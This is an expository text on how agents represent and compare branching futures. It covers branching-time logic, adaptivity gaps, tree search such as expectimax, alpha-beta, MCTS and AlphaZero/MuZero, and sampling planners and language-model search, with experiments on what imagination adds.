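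Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, define a logic called CTL* that makes the difference explicit. It puts one of two quantifiers in front of a statement about a path: A, "for all paths", or E, "for some path". If F means "at some time", there are two ways to connect the bridge robot with the depot:

- AF(depot): whatever happens, the robot gets to the depot at some time.
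- EF(depot): there is at least one way for the robot to get to the depot.

At the start, EF(depot) is true, but AF(depot) is false because the robot might get stuck. Once the robot is behind the locked door with the bridge up, both are false.

In linear time, "sometime" and "not never" mean the same thing. If it is false that the robot never arrives during a run, then it arrives at some time during that run. Leslie Lamport pointed out in *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* (1980) that the two differ in meaning when time branches. He also proved that no linear-time formula is equivalent to the branching-time "not never", which is EF.

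No linear-time formula can express "the robot can still get to the depot". If a robot can either wait at the start indefinitely or walk to the depot and stay there, it can get to the depot from wherever it is. If the road then closes, the only runs left are waiting at the start for ever and staying at the depot for ever, and both were possible before. A linear-time formula holds for a system if it is true of every run, so any formula that held before the road closed must still hold with fewer runs. But "the robot can still get to the depot" was true everywhere before and is now false at the start.

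Lamport found that, conversely, his branching-time logic could not express some linear-time properties, and he concluded that linear time was better for reasoning about concurrent programs. Emerson and Halpern confirmed both results in a more realistic setting but rejected his conclusion. They argued that the results concern two particular logics, and that CTL* can express everything in both. They agreed that linear time is usually enough for checking a finished program, because the aim is to show that properties hold on every run. Branching time is necessary when a specification must guarantee that certain alternatives exist.

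Some researchers also favoured branching time because checking it seemed to take less computation. *Linear vs. Branching Time* (Vardi, 1998) argued that this advantage is perhaps illusory, and that linear-time checking is often easier. That leaves expressive power as the main reason to prefer branching time. Expressive power matters most for an agent when some actions are irreversible. A robot that represents only what will happen cannot distinguish a route it won't take from one it can no longer take.

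### Intentions in a branching world

Bratman's theory of intention, in which plans limit what an agent later considers, needs this distinction. Someone who intends to take one road usually believes that she could take another. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave the theory a logic based on branching time. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, which Rao and Georgeff (1995) described as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The 1991 logic gives intention the same standing as belief and desire, so it doesn't have to be defined in terms of them.

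Logicians commonly represent uncertainty with possible worlds, where an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it hasn't ruled out. Rao and Georgeff made each world a tree instead of a single history. The survey *BDI Logics* (2015) traces the temporal part of their logic to CTL*.

In *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), Rao and Georgeff also showed how to turn a decision tree, the usual diagram of choices and chances, into a set of such worlds. They split the tree at each chance branch and make a separate world for each result, so each world contains only choice branches. The bridge problem becomes two worlds, one where the bridge is down (probability 0.7) and one where it is up (probability 0.3). Route A ends with 8 points in one world and −2 in the other, and the robot learns which world it is in by reading the board.

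The agent's intentions are trees too, and they contain only the branches it has settled on. A robot that has decided to read the board can therefore believe that it could go straight through the door, yet not intend to do so. The logic describes this state of mind but doesn't produce good decisions by itself. In Rao and Georgeff's illustration, the agent deliberates with a decision tree and then uses the possible worlds to form its intentions and reason about them.

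### The adaptivity gap

Contingent plans can be enormous. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, describe a problem with *n* items in which the best plan, drawn as a tree, has at least as many end points as there are ways to pick half of the items. For 40 items, that is about 138 billion. A fixed plan is a list, so it is easy to store, and an agent can often carry out several steps at once because no step has to wait for the result of another.

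Dean and colleagues therefore asked how much an agent loses by using a fixed plan. Their measure, the adaptivity gap, is the value of the best contingent plan divided by the value of the best fixed plan. For a class of problems, the gap is the largest ratio of any problem in the class. In the bridge problem the ratio is 5.8 / 5.0 = 1.16. It would peak at 1.35 if the bridge had a 0.4 probability of being up, because both routes would then be worth 4 points and reading the board would be worth 5.4.

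The ratio depends on where zero is set. If the robot received 10 extra points whatever it did, the ratio would fall to 15.8 / 15.0, or about 1.05, even though reading would still add 0.8 points. An adaptivity gap therefore means little unless zero represents something definite, such as the result of doing nothing.

In the stochastic knapsack problem, an agent puts items into a knapsack of capacity 1. It knows what each item is worth, but it learns an item's size only by putting it in. The first item that doesn't fit earns nothing and ends the attempt. Dean and colleagues give an example with three items, each worth 1 point:

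| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 or 0.6, equally likely |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 or 0.9, equally likely |

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 1 always fits, and item 2 fits only if item 1 was small, so this order is worth 1.5. A contingent plan also starts with item 1 but continues with item 2 if it fits and with item 3 otherwise. It is worth 1.75, which gives a ratio of 7/6, or about 1.17.

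Dean and colleagues proved that the gap in this problem is never more than 4, however many items there are. If sizes above 1 are counted as 1, the sizes of the items an agent tries add up to at most 2, because the items that fit take up at most 1 and the item that overflows adds at most 1. The agent has to commit to an item before it learns the size, so it can't get around this limit by picking items that turn out small. The average sizes of the items it tries therefore also add up to at most 2, on average. This means that even the best contingent plan is worth no more than twice a simple bound calculated for a knapsack of capacity 1. A fixed plan can always earn at least half of that bound, either by trying the single best item or by taking items in order of value per unit of average size, so the best contingent plan is worth at most 4 times as much as the best fixed plan.

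The true limit may be lower. Dean and colleagues found problems with a ratio close to 1.25, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised this to about 1.37. They also studied a riskier version in which an overflow forfeits everything in the knapsack, as when a drone's battery runs out and it loses all its samples. In that version, the gap is between 2 and 8.47.

Gaps are also limited in many problems with submodular value functions, where each new item adds less the more the agent already has. Suppose there are 100 lamps, each attempt to light one succeeds with a probability of 1/100, and the agent has 10,000 attempts. The best fixed plan makes 100 attempts on each lamp and lights about 63 of them. An agent that sees the results can work on one lamp until it lights and then move on, which lights about 96. With more lamps and a proportionally lower chance of success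 per attempt, the ratio of the second number to the first approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that the ratio can't be higher when the results are independent, extra items never reduce the value, and the limit on what the agent may pick is fairly simple, such as a maximum number of items.

Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, allow almost any restriction on the order of steps, as long as an agent may stop partway through any permitted sequence. The gap is then exactly 2. To show that it is no larger, they turn the best contingent plan into a fixed one. The agent first simulates the contingent plan, drawing a random result at each chance branch, and lists the steps it would have taken. It then carries out that list regardless of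 the real results. Bradac and colleagues compare this agent with an imaginary one that gets both the simulated and the real result of every step. The imaginary agent does at least as well as the contingent plan. It has two chances at each item where the real agent has one, so with diminishing returns it does at most twice as well as the real agent.

These gaps stay small partly because the items are independent. When an agent learns the size of one item, it learns how much room is left but nothing about the other items.

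### Problems with an unbounded gap

The board in the bridge problem is different because it carries information about something else. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an extreme case. A prize is in one of *n* boxes, and the agent may make two picks, one of which can be an item that reveals which box holds the prize. A fixed plan can do no better than open two boxes at random, which finds the prize with probability 2/*n*. A contingent plan uses its first pick to find out where the prize is and its second to take it. This makes it at least *n*/2 times as likely to get the prize, which is 50 times for a hundred boxes and grows without limit as boxes are added.

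Costs can have the same effect even when the items are independent. In another of Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's examples, an agent can make repeated attempts to win a single prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 points, the chance of success is 0.1 and each attempt costs 94.82 points. One attempt is worth 100 − 94.82 = 5.18 points on average. A fixed plan of two attempts is worth only 0.36, because the agent makes the second attempt even if it has already won. An agent that keeps trying until it wins makes 10 attempts on average, for an average net gain of about 52 points. This is 10 times as much as the best fixed plan, which is a single attempt. With a smaller chance of success and a cost adjusted to match, the ratio grows without limit.

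Complicated restrictions can also make the gap grow, though much more slowly. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) considers problems with arbitrary rules about which items an agent may try together and which it may keep, as long as every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. For *n* items, the gap can grow roughly as the square of log *n*. In the paper's worst cases, an agent with a contingent plan settles the most valuable items first, then fits the less valuable ones around what it found.

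### How much branching is enough

An agent may not need the whole tree. In *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (2025), Barak, Berlin and colleagues add a cost for each job that an agent tries to finish before a deadline, and rank plans by how much they can branch:

- A fixed list, which the agent works through until the jobs or the time run out.
- A list that the agent may abandon early.
- A list from which the agent may also skip jobs, for example when too little time is left for them.
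- A full tree, in which the next job may depend on everything that has happened.

Letting an agent stop early can greatly increase its gain. In one of their examples, each job earns 2 points, costs 1.99, and has a 1% chance of running so long that no later job can finish. An agent with a fixed list should try only one job, for a gain of 0.01. With 100 such jobs, an agent that stops after the first long one gains about 0.63, or 63 times as much. In other problems, the loss compared with a full tree can still be arbitrarily large if the agent can only stop. If it can skip jobs, the loss never exceeds a constant factor. Such a plan is still a list, with a simple condition attached to each job.

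Barak and Talgam-Cohen instead limit how often the agent may look. In their risky knapsack problem, a plan with one look is worth up to 1.69 times as much as the best fixed plan. In some problems, a full tree is worth at least 1.18 times as much as the best plan with one look.

### Borderline cases

A language model produces text one word (or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, say 0.6 for "tea" and 0.4 for "coffee", and picks one by its probability without comparing what would follow. Each alternative is only one step long, so by itself such a distribution is closer to Sloman's competing responses than to a branching future.

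A language model's next-word probabilities define a tree of possible texts, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words. But the model needn't represent this tree just because a mathematician could derive it. Similarly, the world model that Richens and colleagues extract from an agent's policy needn't be one that the agent uses to plan. If a program has the model write five continuations, scores them and keeps the best, the program and the model together compare branching futures. Experiments can test whether a model also represents later words internally before it picks the next one.

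Another difficult case is an agent that holds two plans at different times. Suppose the robot intends to take Route A, hears that the bridge is up, drops its plan and makes a new one for Route B. An observer could list both plans, but the robot dropped the first before making the second, so it never compared them. An agent can still compare two futures without imagining them simultaneously. It could imagine Route A, store the result of 5.0, imagine Route B, get 4, and then compare the two numbers. Sloman similarly points out that systems that monitor themselves need lasting information to compare what happens in them at different times. A useful test is whether the agent would return to its first plan if the second turned out worse. A robot that had stored both values would do so, while one that had discarded its first plan would have to work it out again.

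The last case is a plan with only one "if", such as the best plan in the bridge problem. One "if" is enough to make a plan contingent, but it has to be about something the agent hasn't observed yet. A robot with the reflex "if the board shows up, turn towards Route B" may behave the same way at the fork as a robot with a contingent plan, but before it gets there it represents neither possibility.

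Somebody could also load the whole contingent plan into a robot's memory. The robot would average 5.8 points without comparing two futures. It doesn't fit any of the three kinds of agent exactly. Its plan contains alternatives, so it isn't linear, but whoever wrote the plan did the comparing. Like the pilot with the checklist, this robot is prepared for the cases that the author foresaw. If workmen lengthen Route B, it will keep taking that route whenever the bridge is up, unless it can also build and compare plans of its own.

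## How alternative futures are generated, scored and cut short

To build and compare plans of its own, an agent needs a way to propose actions, a world model to predict their results, a way to score those results, and a rule for choosing which line of events to extend next and when to stop. These can all be very simple in the bridge problem, where the robot can propose every available action, predict results with a small map, score them by counting points, and stop once it has followed every line to its end. There are only seven lines: two for Route A, one for Route B and four that begin with reading the board.

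An agent with 10 options at each of 6 steps faces 1,000,000 possible sequences of actions, and every further step multiplies that number by 10. If each action also has 100 possible results, 6 steps give 10¹⁸ possible futures. Most problems have so many that a planner has to leave out nearly all of them, and planners differ mainly in how they decide what to leave out.

### Working backwards from the ends

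To compare lines that share a beginning, the agent starts at their ends and works backwards. Let V(s) be the value of situation s:

- At the end of a line, V(s) is the line's score.
- At a choice branch, V(s) is the highest value among the situations that the available actions lead to.
- At a chance branch, V(s) = Σ p(s′) V(s′), the average over the possible next situations s′, weighted by their probabilities p(s′).

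Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax. In the bridge problem, counting all the points of a trip at its end, it goes like this:

| Situation | Branch | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The board shows that the bridge is down | Choice | max(7, 3) = 7 |
| The board shows that the bridge is up | Choice | max(−3, 3) = 3 |
| The robot is about to see the board | Chance | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 |
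| The robot has gone through the door | Chance | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.0 |
| The robot is at the fork | Choice | max(5.8, 5.0, 4) = 5.8 |

A chess program takes the lowest value on the opponent's turns, on the assumption that the opponent will find the reply that is worst for the program. With this rule and no chance branches, the calculation is called minimax.

### Depth limits and estimates

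The simplest way to shrink the tree is to stop after a fixed number of steps. An agent that looks 3 steps ahead instead of 6 considers 1,000 lines instead of a million, but it must score lines that haven't ended.

Suppose the bridge robot looks 2 steps ahead and counts only the points so far. Route A ends within 2 steps and is still worth 5.0. Every other line has only lost points by then and scores −2, so the robot takes Route A without reading the board. If it could also estimate the points still to come, 2 steps would be enough. For example, after reading that the bridge is up and taking one step along Route B, it has lost 2 points and has 5 steps left, so the line gets the correct score of −2 + 10 − 5 = 3. Such estimates are cached foresight, and the more accurate they are, the less the agent has to simulate.

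Chess programs traditionally estimated a position's value with a weighted sum. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the general form as

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

where each f measures a feature of the position, such as the pieces each side has left or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight of that feature. A sum like this is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a pawn, the program appears to be a pawn ahead, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. Programs therefore continue past the depth limit until no important captures are pending.

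An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate, so errors in the estimates don't cancel out. Imagine ten equally good options, with each estimate independently equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 99.9%, so the agent will nearly always expect 1 point too much. Plaat explains that searching deeper can make such errors worse, though this rarely happens in practice.

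A depth limit also leaves traps undetected. Ghallab and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, an agent must explore everything that could follow a situation to find out whether that situation is safe. If the door in the bridge problem locked behind the robot ten steps before the bridge, a robot that looked only five steps ahead would have to rely on its estimates to avoid getting stuck.

### Pruning

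An agent can sometimes discard a branch without affecting its decision. Suppose a chess program has two moves. The opponent has two replies to the first move, which leave the program with 3 or 6 points, so the move is worth 3. The program then finds a reply to its second move that leaves it with 2. It needn't examine any other reply to that move, since the opponent could always choose this one, so the move can't be worth more than 2.

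Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It keeps track of the score that each side can already guarantee and abandons a position as soon as one side would avoid it. The result is the same as that of a full search. For a tree with w options at each of d steps, Plaat gives the smallest number of end positions that a program must examine as

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 10 options and 6 steps, that is 1,999 instead of a million, so a program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. It gets this full benefit only if it examines the best moves first. In the worst order, it saves nothing. Good programs come close to the best case, since the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

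Chance branches are harder to prune because every possible result contributes to the average. To prune one, the agent needs to know the highest score that the unexamined results could bring. Suppose the bridge had a 0.6 probability of being up, and the robot had already found that Route B is worth 4. It then examines Route A and finds that the trip scores −2 if the bridge is up, which contributes 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 to the average. No trip can earn more than 10 points, so the other case adds at most 0.4 × 10 = 4. Route A is therefore worth at most 2.8, and the robot can reject it without working out what happens when the bridge is down.

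Programs also save time with shortcuts that can cause mistakes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several used in Stockfish. One is to check how the position would look if the program passed its turn. Making a move is nearly always better than passing, so if the position would be good enough even after a pass, Stockfish doesn't search further, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. This assumption is wrong in the occasional position where every move does harm.

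### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent can sample the tree instead of searching it systematically. In the simplest method, the agent runs several rollouts for each available action, choosing all later actions by a default rule, and then takes the action with the best average result. With 10 actions, 100 rollouts per action and 6 steps per rollout, it simulates only 6,000 steps.

This method undervalues any action whose benefit depends on choosing well afterwards. Suppose the bridge robot's default rule is to pick a route at random. After reading the board, it takes Route A half the time, for an average of 4.0 points, and Route B half the time, for an average of 3.0. Reading therefore scores 3.5, less than the 5.0 for taking Route A without reading, so the robot never reads the board. Early programs for the board game Go worked this way and played poorly.

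Rémi Coulom's Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, improves the later choices as well. The program builds a tree gradually, and each run has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the present situation, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing an action at each point by a formula.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. Playout: from there it continues with quick or random actions to the end, without storing them.
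4. Backup: it adds the final score to the record of every action in the tree that it used on this run.

In the best-known selection formula, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, the program chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √( ln N / n(a) )

Here Q(a) is the average score of the runs that took action a, n(a) is the number of those runs, and N is the number of runs that reached the situation. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the program has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them.

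The following six runs illustrate the formula in the bridge problem, with c = 10. The robot tries each action once before using the formula.

| Run | First action | Imagined events | Score | Average for Route A | Average for Route B | Average for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Route A | Bridge down | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| 2 | Route B | Arrives | 4 | 8 | 4 | – |
| 3 | Read | Board shows down, takes Route B | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
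| 4 | Route A | Bridge up | −2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Route B | Arrives | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Read | Board shows down, takes Route A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Before run 4, the robot has tried every action once, so the second term is the same for all of them and the robot picks Route A, which has the best average. Before run 6, Route A scores 3 + 9.0 = 12.0, Route B scores 4 + 9.0 = 13.0 and reading scores 3 + 12.7 = 15.7. The robot tries reading again even though Route B has a better average, and this time it imagines a good choice after reading.

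As the runs continue, the tree gains separate records for what to do when the board shows "down" and when it shows "up". The robot takes the better route more often in each case, so the average for reading rises towards 5.8. The program's averages approach the right values without it calculating a maximum directly, because it sends more and more runs to the best option at each choice branch and samples the outcomes at each chance branch.

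When time runs out, the program usually plays the action with the most runs, since a high average might come from a few lucky runs. It can stop at any point and still have an answer. It can also stop early when the remaining runs couldn't change that answer. For example, if it has used 700 of 800 runs, with 450 on the leading action and 200 on the next, the last 100 can't change which action leads.

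### AlphaZero and MuZero

In 2017 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which combines this kind of search with a neural network. When AlphaZero adds a position to its tree, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. AlphaZero uses this estimate instead of simulating the rest of the game in a playout.

The probabilities steer the search. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives a selection formula of this type:

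Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the network's probability for the move. With c = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 1 after 4 runs through the position. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 needs 10,000 runs to get the same bonus, so the program may never try it. The move probabilities therefore reduce the number of moves the program tries from each position, while the estimates reduce how far ahead it has to search.

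AlphaZero's network learned from games that the program played against itself. After each game, training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the share of runs that the search had given each move, and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual result. This training turns the results of simulation into cached foresight. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to propose better moves, and the next search starts from those proposals.

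AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also helps, because errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but now evaluates positions with a small neural network, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design.

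AlphaZero used the rules of the game as its world model. Its successor MuZero, presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learns a model instead. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the final outcome. The program then searches a tree of hidden states, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

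In training, MuZero predicts the rewards, moves and outcomes for five steps of a recorded game, and the training process corrects those predictions. The hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the board. A world model for planning can therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect the agent's choices or score, much as Dennett argued that an inner environment needn't be a replica of the outer one.

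The original MuZero predicts exactly one next hidden state for each action, so its tree has no chance branches. It couldn't plan a different route for each of two things a board might show. Stochastic MuZero, published in 2022, added chance branches and could handle games such as backgammon.

### Planners that compare whole sequences

Tree search suits games because a player chooses from a list of separate moves. A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so robot planners often sample whole sequences of movements instead. In the general approach, called model-predictive control, the robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first one, observes the result and plans again.

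*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot that does this with a world model learned from video. Researchers at Meta first trained a network on ordinary videos by having it predict missing parts. They then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, which predicts how a scene will change after a given movement. It predicts a numerical description of the next image, not the image itself. The robot receives a picture of the goal and plans as follows:

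1. It draws random sequences of movements from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It predicts the result of each sequence and measures how far that result is from the description of the goal.
3. It keeps the best sequences, shifts and narrows the distribution to fit them, and draws again.
4. After several rounds, it makes the first movement of the average sequence, takes a new picture and starts over.

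This way of improving the samples is called the cross-entropy method. With 800 samples and 10 rounds, the robot needed 16 seconds per movement. The same procedure took 4 minutes with a model that generates video, even with only 80 samples.

In that comparison, however, each sequence was only one movement long, so the robot was a next-step agent with a greedy rule. When the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, people supplied some of the foresight by giving the robot three pictures to match in turn: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place.

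The same method can plan longer sequences, but errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the last, and the number of possible sequences rises exponentially with length. The planner may also choose a sequence because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. *V-JEPA 2* limits each movement to about 13 cm because the model had less chance to learn the effects of larger ones, which were rare in the training data.

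Later systems shorten the search with subgoals. A task with 12 steps and 10 options at each step has 10¹² possible sequences. Three known subgoals, 4 steps apart, reduce this to three searches of 10,000 sequences each. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a network on successful demonstrations to propose the subgoals, and uses the cross-entropy method only to find the movements that reach each one. *H-JEPA* (2026) plans at both levels, with an upper model that predicts slow changes over longer periods and ignores details it can't predict. It outperformed single-level planning with less computation, but has not yet been tested in closed-loop control of a physical robot. *RoboJEPA* (2026) instead trains the kind of model used in *V-JEPA 2* on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations, and describes sampling methods as still the main way to choose among complex movements.

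When its sequences have several steps, such a planner does compare futures. All the sequences start from the present, so the present is a choice branch, but they are separate from then on. Like a bridge robot that compares only fixed lines, the planner therefore undervalues information that it could act on later. Murphy notes that this matters less when actions have predictable results, as they mostly do for a robot arm on an undisturbed table.

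An experiment by Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, shows how much a planner can lose when results are unpredictable, even if it replans after every step. Their simulated agent can settle for a safe place worth 0.33 points or try to reach one of two other places, of which one is worth 1 point and the other −1. A cue shows which is which, but visiting it puts the agent in a random location, so the right next move depends both on the cue and on where the agent ends up. Each method had 100 attempts:

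| What the planner represents | Visited the cue | Got the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, with a bonus for information | 55% | 12% |
| Later actions that can't depend on later situations, with a bonus for information | 100% | 1% |
| Later actions that can depend on later situations, without a bonus | 0% | 44% |
| Later actions that can depend on later situations, with a bonus | 100% | 98% |
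| A search tree, with a bonus | 100% | 95% |

All of these agents made a new plan after each observation. The agent in the second row always went to get the information and almost never benefited from it. The agent in the fourth row did as well as the tree search without a tree. For each situation it might be in, it stored probabilities for its later actions. So the planner needs to represent that its later actions can differ by situation, and a tree is only one way to do this. The bonus isn't always necessary either, since expectimax gives reading the board its full value without one.

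Engineers can also add branches to model-predictive control. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planners that use a tree of scenarios, with a separate action for each point in the tree. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 paper and contrasts it with planners that account for many possible disturbances but still produce one sequence of actions, chosen to do best in the worst case. *WorldPlanner* (2025) combines Monte Carlo tree search over a visual world model, which produces a plan, with a sampling controller, which corrects the robot's movements as it follows the plan.

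### Branching with language models

A language model can propose actions, predict their results and score them by writing text, while an outside program manages the tree. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a well-known version, Tree of Thoughts, in 2023. One test was a game in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program prompts the model for possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It prompts the model again to rate how promising each set of remaining numbers is, keeps the best five and requests next steps from each. One branch continues with 10 − 4 = 6 and ends with 4 × 6 = 24.

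A branch here is a partial solution that the program has saved. The program may give the model only one branch at a time, without indicating that others exist.

Newer programs also decide how widely to branch. In a method that Yuichi Inoue and colleagues presented in 2025, the program can prompt the model for a new answer or for an improved version of an earlier one. It chooses based on how well each option has worked so far, using feedback such as the number of tests a piece of code passes. The tree grows wider when new answers help more and deeper when revisions do.

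These programs can return to any earlier point by reloading the text. But an agent may be unable to undo an action such as submitting an order or deleting a file, so it has to predict the results first. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this on websites. The language model suggests several actions, such as clicking different buttons, and describes what the page would probably show after each. It may also imagine a few further steps. The model then rates how much closer each imagined outcome would bring the agent to the goal. The agent takes the highest-rated action, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

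Each candidate action with its predicted outcome is a choice branch. If the model writes only one prediction per action, there are no chance branches. An agent about to click "buy" might predict a confirmation page and overlook the possibility that the item is sold out. To represent both cases, the program would have to request several predictions and give each a probability. The predictions can also be wrong. Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues (2025) found that language models were poor at predicting the next state of a web page. They trained one to describe only what an action would change, since most of a page usually stays the same.

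Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, can branch without an outside program. Such a model may try one approach and, if that fails, return to an earlier point and try another, as a person can explore a maze by following one path at a time and backing out of dead ends. The text is a single sequence, but it can describe a tree of alternatives or even a contingent plan.

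A change of direction in such a text is a branch only if the model goes back to an earlier point and continues differently from there. A model that writes "wait" and then checks the same sum again has only repeated a step. When the model is choosing an action, it also has to use what it found on both branches, so that it can return to the first if the second turns out worse.

Training affects how readily a model backtracks. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, on an arithmetic game similar to the game of 24. Qwen, which already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, improved much more than Llama, which rarely did either. When they first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Llama apparently needed to learn how to search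 before it could benefit from rewards for correct answers.

When a model writes out a search as one text, it has to explore branches one after another, and its failed attempts take up space and can influence what it writes next. Jiayi Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to split up its work instead. At any point, it can start several threads that run at the same time, each with its own instructions. Each thread returns only a short result, so the model can continue without reading the failed attempts.

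## What comparing futures adds to performance

A fair way to measure what an agent gains by comparing futures is to run the same system with and without the search, keeping as much else fixed as possible. In a comparison between two different programs, the one that searches may win because it has a better network or more training.

The best-known test of this kind used AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented the program in 2017. With 5 seconds of tree search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. When its network simply played the move it rated most probable, the rating was 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 had a similar rating, 3,144, so the network was strong by itself, but it would almost never have won a game against the full program. Both used the same network,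 but the search evaluated thousands of positions for each move, while the network alone evaluated one.

### Imagining a single future

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. A box in the wrong corner stays there, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) measures what imagination adds in this puzzle and three other simulated tasks. It describes Agima, a single model that handles both text and images. Agima writes a move, acts as its own world model by generating a picture of the board as it would look afterwards, and uses that picture when it writes the next move.

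The researchers trained Agima on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. It saw the real board only once every five moves and relied on its own pictures in between. It solved 40% of the puzzles. A second version, trained from the same base model on the same puzzles, wrote its moves without pictures and solved 2%.

The researchers also replaced Agima's pictures during the test, either with blank grey images or with correct pictures of what its moves would do:

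| Task | Version without pictures | Agima, own pictures | Agima, blank pictures | Agima, correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with four boxes | 2% | 40% | 1% | 43% |
| Pacman | 1% | 37% | 0% | 81% |
| Maze | 23% | 40% | 8% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 1% | 18% | 1% | 47% |

The test with blank pictures shows that Agima doesn't benefit only from the extra computation. It doesn't show by itself that the task requires imagination, because grey images might disrupt any model trained on informative ones. But the version trained without pictures also did badly, and that explanation doesn't apply to it. As the last column shows, Agima's prediction errors make very little difference in Sokoban but a 44-point difference in Pacman, where it also has to predict a ghost that chases the player.

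In each of these tests, Agima imagined only one sequence of moves and then carried it out. The rise from 2% to 40% therefore came from the rollout, not from comparing futures. The rollout lets the model take into account where the boxes will be when it chooses its fourth move.

### Imagining several futures

To measure that, the researchers trained versions of Agima on three formats of imagination, using the same puzzles for each:

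- In a single rollout, the model imagines one plan and carries it out.
- In local branching, it follows one main plan, but at some points it imagines a different move, rejects it because of the result, and returns to the main plan.
- In whole-plan comparison, it imagines two long plans and picks one.

In these tests, the model had to write its entire solution without seeing the real board again. The puzzles also contained traps. In "deadlock" puzzles, a legal push can ruin the position in a way that shows only later. In "fork" puzzles, several moves are possible and some lead to dead ends. In the Pacman sets, a player who eats the nearer food first can't finish without being caught.

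| Test set | No pictures | Single rollout | Local branching | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 12% | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 5% | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 1% | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 15% | 87% | 84% | 93% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 2% | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 1% | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Pacman, small grid, 2 pellets | 3% | 7% | – | 40% |
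| Pacman, small grid, 4 pellets | 0% | 22% | – | 54% |
| Pacman, small grid, 6 pellets | 2% | 16% | – | 41% |
| Pacman, small grid, 8 pellets | 0% | 16% | – | 37% |
| Pacman, larger grid, 8 pellets | 0% | 5% | – | 12% |

Each Sokoban set has 100 puzzles, so differences of up to about 12 points could be luck. The rise from 22% to 60% on two-box deadlocks is far too large to be luck. Local branching raised the result on four-box forks from 22% to 32%, which is only suggestive, and the small losses, from 27% to 24% and from 87% to 84%, may be luck too. Comparing whole plans didn't help with four boxes. Perhaps the solutions are so long that the pictures near the end are unreliable, which would make comparing two endings close to guessing.

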